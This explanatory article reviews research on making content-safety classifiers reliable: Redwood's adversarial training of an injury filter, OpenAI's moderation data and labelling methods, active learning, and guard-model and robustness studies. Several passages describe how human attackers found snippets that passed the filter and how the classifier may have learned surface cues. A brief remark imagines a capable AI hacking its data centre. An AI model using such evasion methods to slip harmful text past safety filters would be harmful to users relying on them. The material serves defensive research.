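Suppose a filter misses *m* = 0.1% of injurious continuations and rejects *f* = 25% of safe ones. If *q* = 1% of a calm prompt's continuations are injurious, the probability that an accepted one is injurious is about 0.0013%. For a violent prompt with *q* = 80%, the same filter gives a probability of about 0.5%, nearly 400 times higher. The early version of the paper accounted for this by generating 100 continuations of each test prompt, estimating how often the filter would accept one, and giving more weight to prompts with low acceptance rates.

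By this estimate, filtering cut the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to between 0.002% and 0.005%. The baseline classifier already achieved almost all of this drop, reducing the share about 800-fold, compared with about 1,100-fold for the final classifier. Most of the reduction came from using a strict threshold with a classifier trained mostly in the standard way. The confidence intervals for all four classifiers overlap heavily and extend down to zero, and the researchers warned that even these intervals were probably too narrow. They therefore found no detectable benefit from adversarial training on ordinary text.

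The researchers also compared the classifiers at 20 thresholds up to 0.1. Each classifier misses more injuries at looser thresholds, which makes differences between classifiers easier to see, but the versions with more adversarial training looked neither better nor noticeably worse. This is mildly encouraging for adversarial training, because replacing a tenth of the ordinary data with very different text did no visible harm.

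The four classifiers together missed only four different snippets, and the researchers judged just one of them clearly injurious. That snippet mentions a newly introduced character who had died. The first three classifiers missed it and the final one caught it, but the final one missed an ambiguous snippet that the others had caught.

Both the low miss rate and the small loss of quality may depend on the task. Ziegler told Filan that there is nearly always another good way to continue a story. He guessed that such strict thresholds would reduce quality more on tasks that require steering towards a particular result. The test data were also narrower than the size of the archive suggests. The generator had trained on only the first part of the archive in alphabetical order, so its stories were disproportionately about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler agreed that the test might mainly measure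 how well the filter handles injuries in spy stories.

### Harder to attack, by a factor of two

Adversarial training made the classifier's failures take longer for people to find. With the rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one, and the time rose with each version in between. In a smaller comparison without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2, although the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 3.5.

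In this measurement, the attackers did not know which classifier they faced. They had to score below its strict threshold, which the software displayed as the familiar 0.05. Separate contractors then checked that each submission was injurious. An earlier informal trial with a single contractor had suggested that the tool made attacks ten times faster, but in the fuller comparison the speedup was less than twofold.

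Doubling the attack time to 26 minutes is a real improvement, but that is still a short time for a filter that is supposed never to fail. At the baseline's estimated failure rate of 0.003%, a person would have to read about 33,000 ordinary outputs to find one injury. At half a minute each, this would take about 275 hours, more than a thousand times as long as an attack on the baseline. The search therefore found failures much faster than random sampling would, but training on those failures did not measurably reduce the failure rate on ordinary outputs.

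Ziegler and colleagues also tested every classifier on the attacks aimed at the others. Only these results are informative, because a classifier by definition misses every successful attack aimed at itself. On these attacks, later classifiers had lower false negative rates. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier ones, but the snippets that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. This suggests that the final classifier's remaining weaknesses had been there from the start, and that adversarial training had removed some failures without creating many new ones.

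The successful attacks may also have become less severe. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of maximum severity), without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The averages were 6.0 for the baseline, 6.3 with manual examples, 5.5 with paraphrases and 4.6 for the final classifier. The worst of the baseline's ten snippets revealed that a character had only one hand left. The worst of the final classifier's ten implied that a man had died, because his dead daughter sees him smiling at her in the afterlife. But with only ten snippets per classifier and a single rater, the 1.4-point drop from the baseline to the final classifier has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

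Many of the successful attacks were doubtful injuries. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the labellers of the test data had no "Unsure" option, and they labelled many borderline snippets "Yes". Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.39% of the ordinary ones. The average times therefore measure how long it takes to find a snippet that labellers will accept as an injury, and finding a blatant failure might take longer.

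### The revision of September 2022

A few months after announcing the results, the team concluded that it had been too positive about them. dmz wrote that adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated highly egregious ones, and apologised for giving a misleading impression. He didn't think the project had shown a negative result either, since mistakes in the training process could explain the weak gains.

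In quick follow-up work reported in the post, a team member used the rewriting tool to look for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In the snippet, after a peaceful scene in a garden, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The injury is clear, but the classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass. The contractors' milder examples had therefore made the remaining failures look less serious than they could be.

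The team also found that the classifier had failed to learn its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it marked more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had judged most such rewrites injurious. dmz attributed this to the model being small and unable to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

This can be reconciled with the very low miss rates that the paper reports on held-out snippets from each type of attack that a classifier had trained on. Both results make sense if the paper used the strict thresholds and the classifier gave a typical attack snippet a score of, say, 2%, which is far below 50% but ten times the strict threshold. Training would then have slightly raised the classifier's scores for such snippets without teaching it to recognise the injuries in them.

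This would fit a more worrying explanation in the post, where dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attack data. For example, rewriting a passage word by word tends to leave odd phrasing, and a classifier can learn to raise its score whenever the phrasing is odd. Contractors who write in that style will then need longer to get an injury past it, but an injury described in plain prose, or in a style the contractors never used, will be as likely to pass as before.

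The experiment can't rule out that the classifier learned to recognize the contractors' style rather than injuries. Adversarial training also doubled the time it took to find a failure without the tool, so the classifier had probably not just learned to spot the tool's suggestions. However, it had also trained on snippets that contractors wrote by hand, and these may share other signs with the tool-assisted ones. A better check would be to test it on harmless snippets in the contractors' style. Blocking far more of these than of other harmless text would support the suspicion.

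### Which remedies needed an attacker?

Two of the proposed remedies were improvements to the adversarial method. The first was to train on worse failures. The contractors' instructions told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote borderline injuries. dmz suggested rewarding them for severity and giving them better tools for finding severe cases.

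The other was to update the model much more often. The team retrained it only once during the tool-assisted round, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. With small batches and frequent retraining, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly and forced contractors to find new ones. In time, examples with telltale signs would no longer fool it, and attackers would have to write snippets that looked like ordinary text, which the classifier could catch only by learning about injuries themselves.

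The training threshold may have weakened the adversarial data as well. Contractors could submit anything that scored below 0.05, but the finished filter blocked everything above about 0.002. A snippet that scored 0.03 therefore entered the training set as a failure, although the finished filter would have blocked it. According to the early version of the paper, the looser threshold was justified because it produced more data, although that data might be less representative of real failures.

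The other remedies are standard practice. Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad and ambiguous. He wished the team had used a strict definition, covering only clear injuries, to identify failures in testing, and a wider one in training, so that the classifier learned to reject doubtful cases too and had a margin of safety. This change requires better instructions for labellers but no search for failures. It might have changed the results considerably, given how many of the recorded failures were ambiguous.

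The most obvious standard remedy was a larger model. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many failures came from the classifier's limited ability, and other results from the project support this. Showing the model the adversarial examples three to five times as often had almost no effect. Ziegler told Filan that tuning and regularisation (techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely) helped the small model a little. Active learning used labels more efficiently, but the gain was too small to include in the paper. If the small model could not learn from the adversarial examples it already had, a larger model seems a better first step than collecting more examples.

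### Would a larger model have taught anything?

The team was mainly interested in alignment, so it did not see a larger model as the way forward. dmz argued that the classifier could fail "by accident", because it did not understand that a sentence described an injury. He thought a bigger model would improve the results, but researchers would learn little from it about systems that pursue the wrong aims. He preferred tasks in which only a capable system can cause a catastrophe, such as by hacking the data centre it runs in. To move the injury task in that direction, he suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator to avoid them. A weak model would then almost never fail, since it could not describe an injury vividly.

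This is a reasonable argument about what alignment researchers should study, but it doesn't apply to someone who needs a filter to work. A dangerous answer that gets past a safety filter does the same harm whether the filter wasn't capable enough to recognize it or had some deeper fault. Someone who needs a working filter is trying to improve the numbers, so it matters a great deal whether a larger model would have done that more cheaply than the attacks did.

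Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to do substantially better but not to change their basic situation, because they judged that even the best models of 2022 still failed to understand many things that people understand. They did not test this expectation.

In the comments on dmz's post, Quintin Pope described giving the exploding-eyes snippet to GPT-3. It answered wrongly when he simply asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but found the injury when he asked it to go through the text step by step. He said the answer was typical and not hand-picked, though he had adjusted the wording of his instruction to get reliable reasoning.

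Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, replied that this was unsurprising. He argued that the snippet came from a search against one particular classifier, so a different model would often get it right, and that the relevant test is how hard it is to find a failure in GPT-3 by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not just from the change of model. His point seems fair, but one snippet can't show how well the system would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

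Thresholds are also a practical difficulty, because a model that reasons and then answers yes or no gives no score between 0 and 1. Pope suggested asking it several times and blocking the text if enough of the answers were "yes". To imitate a threshold of 0.002 this way, an operator would need about 500 answers per sentence and would block on a single "yes". Sam Marks, another commenter, proposed training an ordinary classifier to read the reasoning together with the story, which would produce a score again.

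Another reader asked why the project had ended even though its leaders had so many ideas for improving it. dmz replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks where a program can check for failures. Someone later asked whether anyone planned to repeat the work with the larger models that had since appeared, but nobody answered under the post.

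### What equal numbers of snippets leave open

Both classifiers trained on the same number of snippets, so a larger training set can't explain the gain against attackers. But the adversarial snippets were much more likely to be injurious than the ordinary ones they replaced. Based on the shares that labellers marked as injurious, the baseline had about 16,600 different injurious snippets and the final classifier had about 21,000. Repeating injurious snippets evened out how often each classifier saw one, but the baseline still saw less variety. Some of the gain might therefore have come from having a quarter more injurious examples, whether or not they were adversarial. A fairer baseline would have used newly collected ordinary snippets, with the same mix of labels, in place of the adversarial ones.

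The same number of snippets can also take different amounts of work. If judging an ordinary snippet takes half a minute, labellers could have judged 80,000 to 130,000 more of them in the 650 to 1,100 hours used for the tool-assisted round. If 10% of these were injurious, as in the original data, they would have included 8,000 to 13,000 injuries, compared with the 3,040 that the contractors wrote. The same hours could also have been used to add second labels, since 89% of the training snippets had only one, or to relabel the data under a clearer definition.

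Redwood did not test any of these alternatives or a larger classifier in this experiment, with or without the adversarial data. The experiment shows that the adversarial data made a small classifier about twice as hard to break for the people who had helped write the data. It cannot show whether spending the same money on a better model or better labels would have improved resistance more.

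## How much do better data and labels help on hard inputs?

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter OpenAI built for its commercial language models. The filter scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI tested several improvements to the data and labels separately. Harmful text was very rare, with 0.04% of sampled user prompts involving self-harm and 0.017% containing hateful threats.

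### Deciding what counts as harmful

OpenAI divided its broad categories by severity. Under hate, for example, it separated calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes, and counted neutral mentions of a group and hate speech quoted for commentary as harmless. The classifier gives eight scores, one for each of the five broad categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

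Redwood's labellers had struggled with a broad definition of injury. Markov and colleagues also found that vague instructions led to inconsistent labels, which interfered with the model's training. They held regular sessions to discuss disagreements, then added examples and clearer rules for borderline cases. Finer subcategories also reduced disagreement between labellers.

They measured the classifier by its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate. The AUPRC is 1 if the classifier ranks every harmful input above every harmless one. If it ranks inputs at random, the AUPRC roughly equals the fraction of all inputs that are harmful.

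The definitions used for labelling affected the results. On public text labelled by OpenAI's rules, the new classifier scored 0.80 for hate, compared with 0.69 for Perspective API, an existing filter for online comments. On comments labelled by the rules of Perspective's own developer, Perspective scored higher on general toxicity, at 0.98 compared with 0.93. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that public safety datasets still use inconsistent categories and that each covers only some of the risks. A developer who pools them may therefore be training on conflicting definitions of harm.

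### Finding and repairing wrong training labels

Even with clear instructions, labellers make mistakes, so OpenAI's auditors rechecked some of the labels. For each category, they checked ten examples that labellers had marked harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5. Harmless text wrongly marked as harmful shows up in the first group, and harmful text that labellers missed can show up in the second. A random sample would have been of little use, because harmful text is so rare that a labeller who marked everything harmless would almost always agree with the auditor. After the audit, the team calculated the labels' F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

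The team also used models to look for mistakes in the training data. It split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half, because a model can memorise the wrong labels in its own training examples. Auditors checked a random sample of the examples where the model disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, labellers redid all the examples with disagreements.

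*Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) refines this check by setting a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on examples labelled with it. If examples labelled harmful get an average harmful score of 0.7, the method flags an example labelled harmless that scores 0.8. If the class is harder for the model to recognise and the average is only 0.3, a score of 0.4 is enough. Northcutt and Jiang reported moderate gains in accuracy when they cleaned image data this way before training.

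Confident learning misses an error when the model gives the true class too low a score, as Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge. If the labeller and the model both classify a subtly harmful passage as harmless, it will therefore stay in the training set with the wrong label. Such misses can be common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of 40,000 test pages from scanned documents, 11.8% of which had wrong or doubtful labels. Confident learning at its default settings found less than a quarter of these. Flagging every page where the model and the label disagreed found 24–38%, depending on the model, but about half or more of the flagged pages had correct labels.

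Repairing labels helps more when the labels are worse. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (2026) tested relabelling on Cora, a network of scientific papers, after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. At the highest noise level, accuracy was 74.6% with suspect examples relabelled and 70.8% without, although results varied by about three points between runs. At the lowest noise level, relabelling made no clear difference (85.8% with it and 86.3% without). *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) used a set of news articles, 20% of which had wrong labels. Automatic repair cut that share to 6.8% and improved the performance of a simple classifier trained on the labels.

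Cleaning labels can also fail to help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that removing suspected labelling errors from a dataset of 870,514 apps never improved the model. All three detection methods agreed on fewer than 1% of the apps, too few to change an average much, and noisy test labels could have hidden any improvement. But the suspected errors also included difficult cases that the model needed to learn the decision boundary. This is a particular danger for a high-reliability filter, because a model can misclassify correctly labelled hard inputs as labelling errors. Sending suspected errors to a person for review is safer than deleting them automatically.

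Developers can also have several people label each example. If three labellers each make independent mistakes on 5% of examples, the majority label will be wrong on only 0.7%. Real labellers' mistakes are less independent, since a passage that misleads one careful person will often mislead another. CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs, has three human labels for each image. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that at least one of the three labels is wrong for 40.2% of the images, and the majority label is wrong for 9.0%.

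A stronger model can act as the extra labeller. In *Protect* (2025), such a model disagreed with about 21% of a safety dataset's original labels, mostly because it judged that harmless items had been marked as failures. The disagreement rate doesn't show which label is right in each case.

### Searching traffic for rare examples

Relabelling a training set cannot add kinds of harmful text that it lacks. Models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually longer, so OpenAI needed labelled examples from that traffic.

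Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare harmful examples. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, labelling 10,000 random inputs yields about 10 harmful examples and 9,990 harmless ones, most of which the classifier probably handles correctly already. Active learning uses the current classifier to help choose which inputs people label. Suppose a pool of a million inputs contains 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier scores 60% of the harmful inputs and 1% of the harmless ones above some cut-off. The group above the cut-off then contains 600 harmful inputs and 9,990 harmless ones, so 5.7% of it is harmful. Labelling 10,000 inputs from this group yields about 570 harmful examples, 57 times as many as random sampling.

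The other 400 harmful inputs are the most important ones to train the filter on, but they are among the 989,410 that scored low, where only about one in 2,500 is harmful. Sampling the inputs that this classifier scores high will never find them, and random labelling will find them even more slowly than before.

OpenAI labelled a mix of inputs from its traffic: some chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. To test this mix against random sampling alone, the team started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of each approach. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 inputs from traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained the model.

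| Category | Share of random sample | Share of actively chosen sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, 6,000 labels would include about two hateful threats with random sampling and 40 with active learning. Classifiers trained on the actively chosen examples also improved more in every category, and up to ten times as much in the rare ones.

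Choosing uncertain inputs finds more harmful examples because harmful and harmless inputs tend to be more evenly mixed near the boundary between them, as *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) explains. If the scores are accurate, half of the inputs that score 0.5 are harmful. With very rare classes, however, the classifier has been trained on too few harmful examples to place the boundary correctly. Uncertainty sampling then selects mostly harmless inputs, according to *GALAXY* (2022). *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes a worse case, in which the classifier has no training examples of a class and so cannot be uncertain about it. The labelling budget may then run out before labellers find an example.

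*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested what happens when the first examples cover only part of a harmful class. The target class was hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. The researchers gave a small language model 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 comments from outside the target class. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, in ten rounds. The researchers measured how much hate against other religions each resulting classifier caught.

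Uncertainty sampling did worst, catching 2% of these comments, compared with 17% for random sampling. The best method, discriminative active learning, caught 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments that look least like the labelled ones. It does not use the main classifier's harm scores, so it can select hateful comments that the main classifier confidently rates as harmless.

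These confident mistakes, which Silcock and Löwe blame for the failure of uncertainty sampling, are probably only part of the explanation. The method selected about 27 hateful comments about other religions, compared with about eight expected from random sampling. Its classifier also caught only 10% of the hate against Muslims, compared with 49% with random sampling. The classifier seems to have become less likely to flag comments in general, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost performance.

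The starting bias did much less harm on an easier task. When the target was news about world events or sport and the first examples covered only world events, every active-learning method found 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. On the hate-speech task, by contrast, every method had precision below 0.2, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms.

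A developer can't know in advance which of these situations applies, so it is worth continuing to label some random inputs, as OpenAI did. These inputs are rarely harmful, but they can include harmful text that the classifier confidently rates as safe.

### Adding synthetic examples

Some of OpenAI's subcategories still had very few harmful examples after several rounds of active learning, so the team had GPT-3 write more. For categories with no data, the first prompts specified random details, such as the narrator and the type of text. Later prompts included a few real examples, and people labelled and inspected the results. The team also built 69,000 curated examples to correct specific mistakes. It used templates that paired the same negative description with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object, which made it harmless.

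Markov and colleagues compared classifiers trained on three datasets: about 90,000 public examples, those plus the 69,000 synthetic examples, and all of these plus 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC on traffic.

| Category | Public only | + synthetic | + traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
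| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic examples helped in seven categories and hurt in one. Traffic examples brought larger gains in every category except sexual content involving minors. Synthetic data barely improved performance on self-harm, but adding traffic examples improved it sevenfold. The order of the additions could affect this comparison, since the synthetic data might have helped less if added after the traffic examples. AUPRC averages over many thresholds, so these figures do not give the false negative rate at any one of them.

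The team also tried to make public data more useful with domain adversarial training. This method trains the model to represent public and traffic text so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart, and it needs no labels for the traffic. Despite its name, it does not search for inputs that break the classifier. When the only labelled data was public, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled traffic was available, it raised that score by only 0.011 and lowered the hate score from 0.843 to 0.818.

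A large amount of synthetic data did not make up for poor labels. The team generated a synthetic set twice the size of its existing labelled training set and labelled each example based on what the prompt had asked for or the examples in the prompt, without checking the generated text. Adding this set made the classifier worse. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research on language models, where adding synthetic data carelessly can degrade a model, but curating the data can avoid the harm or even improve the model.

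Augmentation, which alters existing examples, is most useful when it reproduces a change that the filter will encounter in deployment. *UniGuard* (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as single prompts, answers, conversations and records of AI agents at work. Training on all these formats should make a classifier less likely to treat the format as a sign of harm. Altered examples can also complement generated ones. In an ablation in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), training on both generalised best across three benchmarks.

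Neither method adds much coverage if the generator keeps producing the same few ideas. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a prompt-attack detector whose first version was trained on synthetic data. That version did well on similar text, but its F1 score was only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. The developers then added other languages, more attack types and subtler examples. Stronger regularisation on this wider data raised F1 by only another 0.048, and they concluded that the variety of the data had mattered most.

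### When the classifier learns the wrong cue

A classifier can get a training example right for a bad reason. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a data artefact as an attribute *a* and a label *y* for which

P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*)

In other words, knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This definition covers both useful and misleading clues, so a developer also has to check whether the classifier relies on the attribute when it should not.

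OpenAI found that its classifier had begun to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful. To find more misleading cues, the team deleted words from training examples one by one until the harm score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were actually unsafe. The rest revealed other problems, including reliance on punctuation, apparent memorisation of whole examples and difficulty with misspellings.

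Before each release, OpenAI's staff also looked for unexpected failures. They found that a hash sign raised the hate score, probably because much of the hateful training text came from short tweets, and that harmless sentences containing the word "black", including one about cats, got high hate scores. The team added more synthetic examples and improved the mix of text types. These searches count as red-teaming, so the gains from the curated examples may come partly from adversarial methods.

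The templates work by breaking the link between a cue and its label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) demonstrates this on a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the original training data, examples containing "nobody is" always had the same label. The researchers had a language model write counterparts with the opposite label, which lowered the probability of the original label given that phrase from 1.00 to 0.50 in their validation set. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies the same approach to pairs of images that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe. Adding the safe counterparts improved small classifiers trained on only 2 to 32 examples per class.

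Synthetic data can also create artefacts, as Redwood's attack data may have done. If a language model writes all the harmful examples and real users write the harmless ones, the classifier can learn to recognise machine-written prose and miss harmful text written by people. Generating both classes with the same method, as OpenAI did with its templates, avoids this cue.

### Amount, variety and quality in newer filters

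Several studies from 2025 suggest that extra data of the same kind soon stops improving average scores. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that a guard model (a language model trained to act as a safety filter) trained on only 500 examples, each with a written explanation of the correct answer, came within 3% of a model trained on the full dataset. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that, for content moderation at Meta, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) often needed only a few hundred examples to match ordinary training on tens of thousands.

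Results like these are weak evidence about rare failures. A 3% difference is small on a benchmark but large for a filter that must miss fewer than one harmful input in 1,000. Large sets of careful labels also remain useful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) gives results for two models, released that October, that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. The larger one scored 82.9% F1 on the test set from the 2022 moderation project, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels could still do better than these models.

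Combining datasets does not always add useful variety. In an ablation for *GuardReasoner* (2025), a guard model trained on a mix of public safety datasets did about as well as one trained on a single dataset. For the smallest models, training on data with written reasoning improved on the mix by 6.3% F1. This may be because the public datasets overlap or use conflicting definitions, while written reasoning adds information about why an example is harmful.

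*SafeVision* (2025) varied the data and the training method separately for a small image filter and found that improving either one helped. The new training method raised the filter's score from 36.9% to 73.4% on an older dataset. The filter scored 63.1% with the new dataset alone, and highest with both. These results don't show how the filter handles a kind of harm that is absent from both datasets.

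### Harms that nobody put in the data

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations, deliberately excluding several kinds of failure. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, one guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 31.3% on average across seven unfamiliar kinds. It caught 82.7% of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, 46.3% of jailbreaks and none of the insecure code.

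The researchers then tested whether more varied training data would close the gap. For each unfamiliar kind of failure, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds. This model could do well just because one of the six resembled the new kind, without having learned a general idea of harm. To account for this, they also trained six separate models, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The single model did clearly better than the six combined on some failures, such as hidden use of software tools, but about the same on most. Variety therefore helped mainly when the new failures resembled something in the training data.

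All the methods in this section are limited to known harms. Category definitions and synthetic examples cover only harms the designers thought of, and traffic samples cover only harms that have already appeared and someone has recognised. Even the random stream cannot contain a kind of request that no user has sent yet.

Feng and colleagues tried to work around the limit by adding a detector that flags any conversation unlike the training data, whether or not it seems harmful. The best combination raised average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. But one version of the detector, with recall of 38.1%, also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to its training data cut these false alarms to 7.6% without reducing recall, but the researchers had to know that Swahili was the problem.

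## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training when data change naturally?

The guard models that Feng and colleagues tested did much worse on kinds of harm that their training data lacked. Image classifiers have a similar problem with photographs from a new camera, country or hospital, and researchers have proposed many training methods to reduce this drop in performance. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training set. Specialised methods modify this, for example by giving extra weight to the groups of examples that the model handles worst.

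The best-known comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly cover image models that are small by current standards. They are old now, but they established how to compare methods fairly, and many later papers extend or dispute them.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too, so a method can look robust when it has only made the model more accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two effects. They plotted many ordinary models, with accuracy on the original test set on one axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the other, and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

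ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same acc₁.

The line fits best on rescaled axes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. One of their simulations, a problem with two equally common classes, closely follows this line:

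Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = 0.7 × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

Suppose an ordinary model scores 95% on the original test. The probit of 0.95 is 1.64, and 0.7 times that is 1.15, so the line predicts an accuracy of 87.5% after the shift. A specialised method produces a version that scores 90% on the original test and 84% after the shift. For an ordinary model at 90%, the line predicts only 81.5%, so the new version has an effective robustness of 2.5 points. But it scores 3.5 points lower on the shifted data than the ordinary model it replaced. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness. They argue that a useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

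### Adversarially trained models on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. The natural shifts included two test sets, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Some of the same researchers had helped collect ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes.

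On these new datasets, the robustness methods gave little or no benefit beyond what the models' ordinary accuracy predicted. Training on more data was the only approach that helped across several shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so quantity alone did not explain the gains. The researchers also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and found that more images of the same kind raised accuracy but not effective robustness. They suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might matter more.

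Among the non-standard models, resistance to tiny adversarial pixel changes had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Adversarially trained models did better than their ordinary accuracy would predict on a test that resembled their training. Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and counted a model as correct only if it also classified up to 20 nearly identical neighbouring frames correctly. On two such datasets, the models' average effective robustness, meaning their margin over the predicted accuracy, was 6.7 and 4.9 points. But for ResNet-50, a common image network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the shifted data by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. The models had become more consistent across similar frames but less accurate overall, with two adversarially trained versions scoring 62.4% and 47.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for an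 ordinary ResNet-50.

One adversarially trained model was a clear exception. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, it had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Adversarial training can therefore help with a natural shift, though it did not do so reliably.

The tests also included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. As models improved in the ordinary way, they soon classified many of these images correctly. This supports the competence view of failures, at least when nobody has chosen the inputs to defeat the newer model.

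### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on original and shifted data. R², a measure of fit that is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line, was at least 0.94 for nine of the ten main pairs of datasets. One pair used satellite images, with shifted data from later years and the worst-performing region, and had an R² of 0.984.

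Tuning, longer training and more data of the same kind changed models' accuracy but not the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. This supports standard practice, because a developer who improves the first can expect the second to improve as well.

Some shifts, such as the one in Camelyon17, did not follow the pattern. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours, and its shifted test data come from a hospital absent from the training data. Much of the shift came from differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. A developer who tested only on familiar hospitals could not have known which models would fail there.

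Random noise added to small photographs also weakened the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on the satellite images both kinds followed the same line. Pretraining therefore sometimes adds robustness beyond the gain in ordinary accuracy.

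### Equal tuning and balanced groups

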